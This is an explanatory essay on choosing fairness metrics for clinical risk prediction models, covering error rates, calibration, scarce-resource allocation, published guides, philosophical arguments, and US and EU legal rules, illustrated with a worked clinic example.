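Before an operation or a biopsy, the main worry is harming people who didn't need it. The false positive rate and the positive predictive value both measure this. For predictions that trigger costly care, Chakradeo and colleagues suggest the false discovery rate, which is one minus the positive predictive value.

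Two groups can have the same positive predictive value but very different false positive rates. Suppose an operation does as much harm to a well person as good to an ill one, so that the right threshold is 50%. The original clinic would operate on 200 people in group A and 40 in group B. In each group, half of these people are ill, so predictive parity holds. But the false positive rate is 12.5% in A and 2.2% in B, so a well person in A is more than five times as likely to have a needless operation as one in B. The positive predictive value is the better guide here, because patients who have the operation are equally likely to be ill in either group. The false positive rates differ because more people in A reach a 50% risk.

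However, predictive parity wouldn't be a good rule for every threshold. At a 20% threshold, the positive predictive values are 35% and 30%. The least harmful way for the clinic to equalize them would be to stop treating 100 of the 160 people in B with a 25% risk, which would reduce B's benefit from 25 to 18.75 per 1,000. Requiring a minimum positive predictive value in each group avoids that. A group may still meet the minimum when some of its patients shouldn't have the operation, because others at very high risk raise the average. Checking calibration just above the threshold would reveal the patients who shouldn't have it.

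Matos and colleagues use prostate biopsies as an example of a task with a trustworthy outcome. Doctors may refer men for a biopsy when a blood marker, PSA, is about 3 ng/mL or higher, but few of those men have high-grade cancer. The biopsy reliably shows who does, so it is a sensible standard for judging a model. But the records contain results only for men who had a biopsy. If one group has less access to follow-up, its missing results could distort the comparison between groups. Matos and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether known risk factors explain the difference in how often the model flags each group. If those factors don't explain it, the developers may have missed a risk factor or selected their patients badly.

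The case for equal false positive rates is strongest for coercive measures such as detention, from which the person flagged may gain nothing. People who pose no danger have clear grounds to complain if officials detain them more often because of their group. But if risk differs between groups, equalizing the rate means detaining some people at a lower risk than others who go free. Paulus and Kent say that fairness criteria are relevant to such decisions but don't choose one, and they want patients, clinicians and legal experts to help decide.

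Whether a false positive is a harm depends on how clinicians respond to it. Matos and colleagues describe intensive care models with higher false positive rates for older people, Black people, women and people from poorer communities. The higher rate gives these patients extra care if a flag brings closer monitoring, but it is a serious injustice if a flag leads a doctor to discuss ending treatment with a patient who would have survived.

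### Places in a scarce program

When a program can't take everyone, the simplest fair rule is to rank people by need. A matching definition, conditional statistical parity, requires that people with the same need have the same chance of a place in every group. If *L* is a measure of need, then for every level *l*,

P(*D* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *G* = B)

Taking the highest-risk patients first satisfies this definition when *L* is the patient's risk. With 240 places, the clinic takes everyone at 50% risk, whatever their group, and nobody else. With 340 places, it has 100 left for the 460 people at 25%. A lottery would give each of them a 22% chance, with about 65 of the places going to group A and 35 to group B. Favoring either group would reach as many ill people but violate the definition.

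Matos and colleagues recommend conditional statistical parity as long as the measure of need and the sensitive attribute don't interact. Suppose the program measured need by the number of chronic conditions, and each condition raised the risk of a crisis more in one group than in the other. People with the same count but from different groups would have different needs, so treating them alike would be a mistake.

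Choosing *L* is also a difficult question of fairness, as Paulus and Kent point out. The cost-based tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied treats Black and white patients alike at the same predicted cost, so it meets the definition if *L* measures need by predicted cost, but not if *L* measures need by chronic illness. Ranking by risk also assumes that the people at highest risk gain the most from the program, which isn't always true.

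Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, propose a different test for scarce resources. They argue that what matters is the order of patients across groups, since patients compete with everyone and not just with their own group. For a yes-or-no outcome, the measure of this is the cross-group AUC:

xAUC(A, B) = P(an ill person in A has a higher score than a well person in B)

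The reverse, xAUC(B, A), compares ill people in B with well people in A. Wang and colleagues extend the idea to outcomes that happen at different times, where the model should give a higher score to whoever falls ill first. They cite the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which they interpret to mean that people with similar medical need should have a similar chance of being correctly prioritized.

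In the original clinic, with ties counted as half, an ill person in A outranks a well person in B 89% of the time, while an ill person in B outranks a well person in A only 60% of the time. By this measure the ranking is very unfair to group B, even though it never puts anyone below a person with a lower risk. The measure has the same weakness as error rates, because it compares people by what later happened to them, which the clinic couldn't know when it filled the places. To narrow the gap, the clinic would have to move people in B above people in A who have a higher risk.

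Wang and colleagues object to calibration in this setting, arguing that a perfectly calibrated score can still put people in entirely the wrong order. This is possible only under the looser definition of calibration, which doesn't require a score to equal the risk. Their objection does apply to a calibrated score that distinguishes poorly between high-risk and low-risk patients. The cross-group measure could also reveal a real fault, such as scores that are too low for everyone in one group. A large gap on that measure is therefore a good reason to check calibration, but a weak reason to reorder the patients.

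Roy and colleagues face a similar problem with programs that support patients after they leave the hospital. They prioritize equal missed-case rates, because a missed patient loses help that was meant to narrow existing disparities, while a false alarm "only wastes resources". But they note that home nurses have limited time. When the program is full, giving a place to a low-risk patient keeps someone else out. In the example with 240 places, equalizing missed-case rates means reaching 15 fewer ill people.

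### Outcomes that the records capture unequally

All the measures so far, apart from demographic and conditional parity, compare the model with the recorded outcome. Such measures are called bias-preserving metrics, a term from a 2021 law article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. A model that reproduced the records exactly would have an error rate of zero in every group, even if doctors had missed half the illness in one of them. Bias-transforming metrics, such as demographic parity, don't use the recorded outcome, so using them doesn't require assuming that the pattern in the records should continue.

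Whether the second type is the more just choice, as the names suggest, depends on what is wrong with the data. Paulus and Kent describe a case where the records clearly can't be trusted. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities partly because they look for them more often there. A model trained on those diagnoses would direct still more screening to people who already get plenty, and the extra screening would find more cancers. Good calibration on the diagnoses would not rule out this problem.

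A label-free metric can draw attention to such a problem but can't measure its size. When doctors had missed half the illness in group B, the clinic treated 50% of A and 4% of B. With accurate records it would treat 50% and 20%. Both gaps are large, and the flagging rates alone don't show that the right figure for B is 20%. If the clinic raised B's share to 50% to match A, it would treat 300 people in B whose true risk is 5%, and B's benefit per 1,000 would fall from 15 under the faulty records to about −31.

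Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric of this type might have revealed the bias in the cost-based tool earlier. Simple demographic parity probably wouldn't have. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues but received 17.7% of the automatic places, so an auditor who compared only selection rates would have concluded that the tool favored them. The bias appears only in a comparison of Black and white patients who are equally ill, which requires conditional parity and a measure of illness that doesn't depend on cost.

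Matos and colleagues describe a real model that predicts whether glaucoma patients will need surgery within a year, based on nearly 40,000 patients in seven US health systems. Records of surgery partly reflect who could get an operation, so there is some reason to compare how often the model flags patients in each group. The gap in flagging rates between men and women was 0.134 when the model left out sex, race and ethnicity, and 0.038 when it included them. Removing these attributes therefore doesn't guarantee demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates across groups.

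### A review of 63 metrics

Matos and colleagues published the most thorough of the guides in May 2026. They included 42 studies, of which 20 came from AI research, 14 from biomedicine and eight from applied ethics. Forty-eight of the 63 metrics depend on the recorded outcome and 33 on a decision threshold. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility.

Their decision diagram leads the user to a type of metric through three questions:

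1. Is the pattern in the recorded outcomes acceptable as a reference? If not, use a metric that ignores the outcome.
2. Is the concern with the risk score itself or with the decision after a threshold?
3. For metrics that use the outcome, which aspect of performance matters? For scores, the options are calibration, ranking and overall fit. For decisions, they are single error rates, summaries such as accuracy, and clinical utility.

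Calibration would suit a doctor who discusses a risk with a patient, because they use the score itself. If a hospital has settled on a treatment threshold, fairness concerns the resulting decision, and clinical utility would suit the task better.

The first question combines two problems that can call for opposite responses. The records may be wrong, or they may accurately show an unjust difference in health. Suppose group A has twice as much disease as group B because its members live beside a polluting factory. Many people would call this pattern unacceptable, and the diagram would then lead them toward demographic parity. But flagging both groups at the same rate would take treatment away from people the pollution has made ill. The question should be whether the records are accurate, rather than whether the pattern is acceptable. The diagram also has no question about capacity, so it doesn't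 account for the limit in a program with 240 places.

Matos and colleagues then recommend only a few of the metrics, each under a stated condition, and class the rest as usable with caution or inadvisable.

| Metric | Advice | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | There is a clear clinical rationale |
| Equal AUROC | Recommended | Report it with a measure of calibration |
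| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended | The measure of need doesn't interact with the sensitive attribute |
| Calibration within groups | Caution | Show a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Equal sensitivity, equal false positive rate | Caution | Report them together, at a relevant threshold |
| Demographic parity | Caution | The groups don't differ in risk |
| Worst group's sensitivity | Caution | One small group with a poor result can dominate |
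| Equalized odds | Inadvisable | It merges two rates into one unclear figure |
| Equal accuracy | Inadvisable | It treats all errors alike |

Calibration ranks below equal AUROC because, although Matos and colleagues consider it desirable in principle, they find that the literature doesn't define its fairness versions precisely. They also insist on a calibration plot, because a single number can treat overestimates and underestimates alike.

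Matos and colleagues' most striking advice is against equalized odds, which is among the most widely used definitions. They accept looking at sensitivity and the false positive rate side by side, but object that researchers combine the two gaps between groups into one number in different ways, and that the result is hard to interpret. For the original clinic's rule, taking the larger gap, as Roy and colleagues do, gives 0.275, while the ratio-based formula that Kurian and colleagues used gives 0.47. Neither number shows whether a group suffers from missed cases or from needless treatment. Matos and colleagues add that the word "odds" is misleading, and that equalized odds and predictive parity can't both hold when prevalence differs between groups.

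The argument about merging is sound, but it applies to a way of reporting equalized odds and not to the definition itself, which can be checked by comparing the two rates separately. The incompatibility counts just as much against predictive parity, which gets the milder verdict. The better reason to avoid enforcing equalized odds is that doing so can make care worse for every group, as the earlier experiments showed. Matos and colleagues make a similar point when they say that fairness should mean a minimum acceptable performance for all groups, not parity regardless of the consequences.

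They also acknowledge that their ratings are qualitative judgments and still need testing in simulations and on real data. Even subgroup net benefit, their preferred measure of clinical utility, needs more evaluation.

### Where other guides disagree

Other recent advice is more favorable to equalized odds. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, a review of screening models for primary care, recommends considering equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration together. In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus calls equalized odds more appropriate than demographic parity when outcome rates differ between groups.

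| Guide | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Calibration within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matos and colleagues | Inadvisable | With caution, if risk doesn't differ | With caution, and with plots |
| Markus | More suitable when outcome rates differ | Less suitable when outcome rates differ | Not enough, even with AUROC |
| *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* | Consider it | Consider it | Consider it |
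| Wang and colleagues, for scarce resources | Prefer measures of this family | Inefficient if risk differs | Less important than the order of patients |

Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Reporting several fairness measures, as the prediabetes review advises, makes sense for an audit because each can reveal a different fault. But it doesn't help a developer who must choose one to optimize because a model can't satisfy them all at once.

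Markus built models from Dutch primary care records to predict hospital readmission in 44,938 patients and dementia in 30,985. The AUROC differed by less than 0.02 between men and women in both tasks, and she saw no clear difference in the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome. But women had a lower sensitivity and false positive rate than men for readmission, and a higher sensitivity and false positive rate for dementia. She concludes that checking ranking and calibration isn't enough to find disparities between groups.

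An accurate model could easily produce the readmission result, because fewer women than men were readmitted (9.8% against 12.2%). Women also had slightly less recorded dementia than men (2.1% against 2.5%), yet the dementia model flagged them more readily. It may overestimate women's risk, or women's risks may be more spread out than men's. The Brier score can't settle this because, as Matos and colleagues point out, it mixes calibration with ranking. A calibration plot for each sex probably could. Markus is right that the error rates revealed something the other figures had missed, but they don't show whether anyone got the wrong care.

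Hoche and colleagues agree with Matos and colleagues that a minimum level of performance can be a reasonable goal, but they give different advice on metrics. When a disease is more common in one group, Hoche and colleagues prefer measures that prevalence doesn't affect, such as equal opportunity. However, choosing equal opportunity doesn't remove the effect of prevalence. Although the formula for sensitivity doesn't include prevalence, sensitivity at a single threshold is usually higher in a group with more disease, as it was in the original clinic.

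Their advice on when to act is more useful. A large enough sample will make a trivial gap statistically significant, so they also ask how big the gap is, how many patients it affects and how serious the resulting errors are. If a model does badly for a very small group, and fixing the problem would make the model worse overall, they would document the problem and restrict the model's use. The restriction protects the group from bad predictions, but it also denies its members whatever help the model gives everyone else.

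Readers who compare these guides also need to check how each one defines its terms. Hoche and colleagues define equalized odds as equal AUROC, but two groups can have the same AUROC and very different error rates at the threshold doctors use. Chakradeo and colleagues advise clinicians to pay less attention to a metric's name and find out exactly which numbers the researchers compared.

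## One definition for all uses, or one for each

The guides disagree about which definition suits which task, but most of them assume that the choice should depend on the task. The argument for that assumption has three premises:

1. The fairness definitions conflict, so a model usually can't satisfy them all.
2. Each definition protects patients against a different harm.
3. The harms at stake differ from one clinical task to another.

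If so, no single definition of fairness can serve every task. Several philosophers and statisticians reject this conclusion, although it sounds like common sense, and some of its premises are weaker than others.

### Testing the premises

Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved that the definitions conflict whenever prevalence differs between groups and prediction is imperfect. Philosophers have since tried to avoid the conflict by replacing calibration with a weaker condition. One candidate, base rate tracking, requires only that the average scores of two groups differ by the same amount as their prevalence. In the original clinic, group A's average score would have to be 10 points higher than group B's, but no particular score would have to match the real risk.

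Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that even this requirement is incompatible with equalized odds, apart from trivial cases. In the clinic, suppose that well people have an average score of *x* in both groups and ill people have an average score of *y* in both, as equalized odds requires. Group A has 10 percentage points more illness, so its average score is higher by 0.10 × (*y* − *x*). This matches the 10-point difference in illness only if *y* − *x* = 1, which means that every ill person scores 100% and every well person scores 0%.

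In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) found a condition weaker than calibration, which they call Spanning, that can hold together with equalized odds. Every calibrated score meets Spanning, but a score that meets both Spanning and equalized odds is normally not calibrated, and calibration is the property that treatment decisions need most. A doctor who applied a guideline's 20% threshold to such a score could still end up treating the two groups at different levels of risk.

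The premise about harms is the weakest of the three. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index, race and ethnicity, using a US health survey of 18,000 people. They assumed that a blood test is worth having when the risk is above 1.5%. If that threshold applied to everyone, 1.7% of white people with diabetes would go without a test, compared with less than 0.1% of Asian people with diabetes.

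| Rule | Threshold for white people | Threshold for Asian people |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Equal shares tested (85%) | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Equal missed-case rates (0.7%) | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Equalizing missed-case rates here would make the rate for Asian people at least seven times as high, and it would give white people with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% a test that isn't worth the trouble. So a definition that concerns a harm doesn't necessarily reduce it. A safer claim is that a gap in each rate can be a sign of a particular harm. That claim supports choosing which rates to check according to the model's use, but it gives less support for choosing which definition to enforce that way.

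The harms clearly differ between tasks, and even critics of equal error rates rely on this. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would still compare error rates when auditing speech recognition, where leading systems made twice as many mistakes with Black speakers as with white ones. There is little reason to expect Black speakers to be much harder to transcribe, so the gap is a good sign of neglect. Diabetes risk does differ between groups, so a gap in the rate of missed diabetes is a much weaker sign of neglect.

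Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because one formula might cover many harms. The formula for net benefit is the same for a statin, a biopsy and a blood test, and only the threshold changes. A single definition could require that each group get as much net benefit as the model can give it, with the threshold reflecting the differences between tasks. The argument for choosing a definition for each use therefore also needs the premise that no general measure accounts for everything at stake. That seems right when places are scarce, and for harms such as stigma, which net benefit leaves out. It is much less obvious for an ordinary treatment decision.

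### Coins, rooms and calibration

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the conflicting definitions are not requirements of fairness. In his example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

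This algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant information and makes the best predictions anyone could make. Suppose the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
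| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

Nearly every rate is worse in room B, although heads are equally common in both rooms. Hedden tests the algorithm against eleven statistical criteria and finds that it violates all of them except calibration within groups, which it can't violate. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, none of the other ten can be necessary for fairness. Even an unrealistic counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity.

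Hedden allows that a gap in error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that a calibrated algorithm may be unfair for other reasons. His argument is about predictions, not what people do with them. If a fair algorithm has bad effects on a disadvantaged group and nobody can prevent those effects another way, he thinks there can be good reason to change the algorithm or stop using it.

A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts Hedden's argument but doubts its relevance to most machine learning. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a clinical model predicts one patient's outcome from the records of many other people. The difference matters because developers don't know patients' true risks, and a calibrated model with poor information about one group can still make avoidable mistakes in that group. Hedden could answer that the resulting gap in error rates is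 evidence of bad modeling but is not itself unfair. That answer is consistent, but it gives auditors a reason to keep checking error rates.

Calibration is also less secure as a fairness criterion than the coin case suggests, because surviving a counterexample doesn't show that fairness requires it. Hedden argues for it on the grounds that a score should be equally strong evidence whoever receives it. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, replies that people don't usually apply this standard outside algorithms. He argues that in hiring, for example, we don't treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias. In medicine, calibration matters even if a lack of it isn't unfair, because miscalibrated scores lead to the wrong treatment.

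Every patient also belongs to many groups. In the clinic's group B, 160 people have a score of 25%, and 40 of them are ill. Suppose half of the 160 are women, and that 32 of the women and 8 of the men are ill. The score is exactly right for group B, but the women's real risk is 40% and the men's is 10%, so the clinic's 20% threshold gives those men a treatment they would be better off without. Adding sex to the model would fix this, but the same problem could remain for age, income and every combination of the three. Requiring calibration in every conceivable group would be unrealistic, because ill people are a group too, and they would all need a score of 100%. Someone has to decide which groups count, and the sensible choice depends on the model's use, so it would differ between a pregnancy test and a prostate biopsy.

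### Accurate risks and one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the original clinic's standard, which is to apply one threshold to everybody and use the most accurate risk estimates available, even if those estimates use race or sex. They point out that practitioners worked this way long before computer scientists proposed the formal definitions.

Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this would fail as a universal rule. They make exceptions for unequal costs and scarce places. They also note that a cautious decision maker may reasonably treat people differently when their estimates are less certain, and that the value of a decision about one person can depend on what happens to others.

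Such effects on other people can change a threshold a lot when a disease is infectious. In the original clinic, the benefit of treating an ill person is four times the harm of treating a well one, so the threshold is 20%. Suppose the disease were contagious, and treating each ill person also protected three housemates, who each benefited as much as the patient. The benefit would then be 16 times the harm, and the threshold would fall to 1/17, or about 6%. If people in one group mostly lived alone and people in the other lived in crowded homes, treating a case would benefit more people in the second group. The groups should then have different thresholds, whether or not anyone wanted to equalize a rate.

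In a 2023 revision of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel, with three further authors, separate decisions whose value people broadly agree on, such as diabetes screening, from decisions where people want different things, such as college admissions. For the second kind, they recommend treating the algorithm as a policy and choosing the policy with the best consequences in its setting, rather than applying a threshold or other formula. They also prove that, for natural sets of goals, the popular fairness definitions almost always lead to policies that everyone would judge worse than some available alternative.

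Corbett-Davies and Goel are the best-known critics of choosing among fairness metrics. They oppose picking from a list of parity metrics, but they do base their choice on how a model will be used. They disagree less than it seems with guides such as the one by Matos and colleagues, which also puts a measure of clinical benefit at the top of its list.

### Equal error rates as a right

Another view is that unequal error rates wrong people whatever the model is used for, even if equal rates wouldn't produce better results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the general form of this view, in which a fairness constraint is an end in itself, like a moral rule against lying. They accept that the view is defensible but don't share it.

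The view is most attractive from the position of someone harmed by a mistake. A well person in group A who has a needless operation could never have benefited from it. Well people in group B were like her in the only respect that matters, but the hospital exposed them to a much lower risk of the same mistake. We would similarly worry about a court that convicted innocent people from one neighborhood twice as often as innocent people from another, even if every judge applied the same standard of proof.

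But the hospital couldn't know she was well, and it treated everyone with her level of risk the same way. The courtroom example is persuasive partly because we suspect that something, such as heavier policing, makes innocent people from one neighborhood look guilty. If medical records are similarly distorted, unequal error rates do deserve suspicion. The objection is then to the distortion, and whether it holds depends on the facts of the case.

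Hedden's rooms example directly tests the view that one fairness definition applies to every use. To keep that view, its defender has to say that the algorithm wrongs the people in room B. She could say instead that rooms don't matter because they have no history of oppression, and Hedden stresses that he doesn't regard room membership as comparable to race. But that reply makes the wrong depend on context, so it no longer defends a single definition and comes close to choosing one for each use.

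Requiring equal error rates can also be too lenient. *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, which defends the use of several fairness measures, warns that equalized odds tends to miss unfairness when the sensitive attribute has itself affected people's qualifications. For example, a transplant program might select patients who are likely to survive for five years, when poor housing has lowered that chance for many people in one group. The program could meet equalized odds exactly, by selecting the same share of patients who would survive and the same share of those who would not in both groups, and still give far fewer organs to the group with worse housing.

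### Separating fair prediction from fair allocation

Part of this dispute may come from treating two questions as one. In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) divides an algorithmic decision into two steps. A predictive model turns facts about a person into a probability. A decision function then uses that probability, and possibly other facts about the person, to pick an option based on the value of the possible outcomes.

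Prediction and decision have different aims, so Beigang thinks they can be unfair in different ways. A prediction should be accurate, and it is unfair if it contains systematic errors about one group. A decision distributes something good or bad, and it is unfair if the distribution conflicts with the principles of justice that apply to it. He argues that it is confused to call a decision "accurate" or to ask for one formula that determines whether the whole system is permissible.

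The original clinic fits this scheme well. It used one set of scores for a harmless test, an unpleasant treatment and a scarce care program. The scores were equally good or bad in all three uses, so a developer could check them once, but each decision raised different questions. On this view, Hedden is mostly right about the scores, and the guides are mostly right that what counts as a fair decision depends on the task.

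Hedden recommends a similar division of labor. He gives the example of a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality. It could exempt poor drivers from a congestion charge, but it would do better to charge everybody and cut taxes for people with low incomes. In the same way, a hospital could leave an accurate score unchanged and deal with injustice through its thresholds, budget or outreach. He concedes that this isn't always possible. A company that sells a model can't change the tax code, and it may have no say in how a hospital uses the scores.

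Prediction and decision are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, agree that people should stop confusing the two, but hold that fairness concerns only what decisions do to human lives, so "fair prediction" is a misnomer. That goes too far for medicine, where patients are sometimes given the prediction itself. A family told an exaggerated risk of death is harmed by the prediction before anyone makes a decision.

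The choice of what to predict is harder to place in Beigang's division between a prediction and its use. The care management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so by that standard the prediction was fair. The rule for using it was also the same for everybody. The unfairness came from using predicted cost as a measure of medical need, which a hospital would not discover by examining either step alone. A hospital that adopts Beigang's division therefore also needs to check whether the predicted outcome is the one the decision should depend on.

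With that addition, the proposal removes much of the disagreement, but when places are scarce, people who agree on every patient's risk can still disagree about who should get them.

### How a choice by use can go wrong

If a hospital lets the definition vary with the task, the most obvious danger is metric shopping, in which a developer calculates many fairness metrics and advertises the one that the model passes. Two companies could do this with the same patients, one selling the original clinic's rule and the other selling the version that satisfies equalized odds.

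| | One 20% threshold | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, A / B | 87.5% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 40.6% / 15.6% | 12.5% / 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value, A / B | 35% / 30% | 50% / 30.8% |
| Benefit per 1,000, A / B | 93.75 / 25 | 75 / 21.9 |

The first company can report that its flags are almost equally reliable in both groups, with a gap of 5 points compared with 19 for its competitor's. The second can report that its error rates are identical in both groups, while its competitor's sensitivity differs by 27.5 points. Both claims are true, but a buyer who sees only them can't tell which product benefits patients more.

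It helps to name the metric before testing, as drug companies have to do with a trial's main outcome. But the metric alone isn't enough, because choosing the threshold after testing gives just as much freedom to get a favorable result. The original score meets predictive parity at a threshold of 50% and equal opportunity at 5%. A useful commitment has to cover the metric, the threshold, the groups and the largest gap the hospital will accept. It would also be better if the hospital made these choices, since the developer has a product to sell.

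Hoche and colleagues suggest calculating several metrics to see whether a problem shows up under more than one. That makes it harder to hide a bad result, but it also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%. Matos and colleagues complain that fairness studies rarely give confidence intervals, so readers often can't judge which gaps are noise.

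Setting one fairness definition for each use, rather than letting each developer choose, makes products easier to compare because every sepsis alarm gets the same test. Different uses can have different definitions because it makes little sense to compare the fairness of a sepsis alarm with that of a statin calculator. A simple safeguard is to publish the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives in each group at each threshold that doctors use, along with a calibration plot. Anybody can then use the four numbers to calculate sensitivity, predictive values, net benefit and most other threshold-based metrics, including any the developer chose not to report.

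One model often serves several uses, which is a problem if each use needs its own fairness definition. Beigang's distinction suggests that the developer should make the scores as accurate as possible and leave any fairness adjustment to the decision stage, where it affects only that decision. A constraint during training, like the one in the statin experiment, distorts the scores for everyone who uses them. This approach doesn't work when a product shows only an alarm and hides the score.

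Setting minimum rates for every group prevents a developer from passing by making the better-served group worse off. But somebody still has to decide which rate needs a minimum and how high it should be, and those decisions depend on the use as much as the choice of a parity criterion does.

### Whose values decide

A more serious objection than the practical ones is that choosing a metric looks like a technical decision, which hides the moral judgment involved. Hoche and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to state a "fairness goal" before they correct anything. The goal might be the smallest gap between groups or, as in minimax fairness, the best result for the worst-served group. Stating the goal doesn't justify it, but it lets patients and doctors challenge it.

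Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked the public. Their example comes from the courts, where people can go to jail for missing a hearing and a free ride would help some of them attend. In their simulated city, 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have hearings, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, and the budget for rides is $10,000. Spending it to get as many people as possible to court raises attendance by 730 but gives Black residents only about 30% of the rides. Giving them half of the rides raises attendance by 710.

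Of 144 Americans who saw this trade-off, only 19% chose the most efficient option. The most popular choice was to match the population, which meant 20 fewer appearances, and many people wanted to give Black residents more than half. The survey is small and concerns court hearings, so a hospital can't use it to decide how to fill a care program. It does suggest that developers who maximize total benefit by default are making a choice that most people might not make. Respondents also disagreed widely, so consultation can inform a decision without settling it.

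Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) urges policymakers to encourage developers to work with patient advocacy groups and civil society organizations. It also notes that a hospital may do better to keep a clinician in charge of the decision, or not to use the model. Its claim that every technical fix for unfairness reduces accuracy is too broad, since better labels and recalibration can help one group without harming another, but its advice on participation doesn't depend on that claim. Patients are well placed to judge how bad a needless biopsy is, and that judgment sets the decision threshold. They are less able to choose between equalized odds and predictive parity, so anyone who asks them to should show them what each would mean for their care.

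### What law and reporting rules require

United States law does not settle which fairness definition a hospital should use. Its closest thing to a general statistical test is the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects, whatever its purpose. In the leading case, from 1971, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most Black workers and had little to do with the job. As Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, the doctrine applies only in certain areas, such as employment and housing, and forbids only unjustified disparities.

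Some researchers connect it with the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from employment cases that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Matos and colleagues point out that meeting this rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with the law. The original clinic would fail the rule badly because it treats 20% of group B and 50% of group A, even though the difference comes entirely from the patients' risks.

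In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. As issued, the regulations forbid discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals and other covered organizations must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The regulations don't ban these inputs, name a fairness metric or say how large a gap between groups is allowed. The duty to find tools would not cover one that predicts cost without using any of these traits, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to it.

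An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, so a hospital should check both the current text of the regulations and how the government enforces them.

American law may do more to limit how fairness can be achieved than to define it. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that courts are suspicious of government decisions that depend explicitly on race, but the usual way to equalize rates is to give racial groups different thresholds. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues add that even including race to correct miscalibrated scores can be legally restricted. A public hospital could therefore be allowed to measure fairness by a certain definition but face legal risk if it tried to meet that definition.

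Lawmakers probably came closest to setting a legal definition of fairness in Idaho, where a 2019 bill would have required tools that assess defendants before trial to have equal error rates across groups. The bill did not pass, and it did not concern medicine.

The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care. It prohibits indirect discrimination, meaning an apparently neutral practice that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Matos and colleagues consider conditional statistical parity a good match for EU non-discrimination law because it compares people who are alike in the factors that legitimately affect a decision. This is an interpretation by scholars. The directive contains no such formula and does not specify which factors are legitimate, the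 question on which the parties usually disagree.

Reporting guidelines are looser still. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update of a guideline on how to report clinical prediction models, authors should describe what they did about fairness and why, and report performance in important subgroups. Matos and colleagues find that TRIPOD+AI and two similar guidelines, FUTURE-AI and STANDING Together, are cautious about fairness and give few specifics, which they attribute partly to the poor state of fairness metrics. A developer can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still pick whichever definition the model happens to satisfy, as long as the paper gives a reason.
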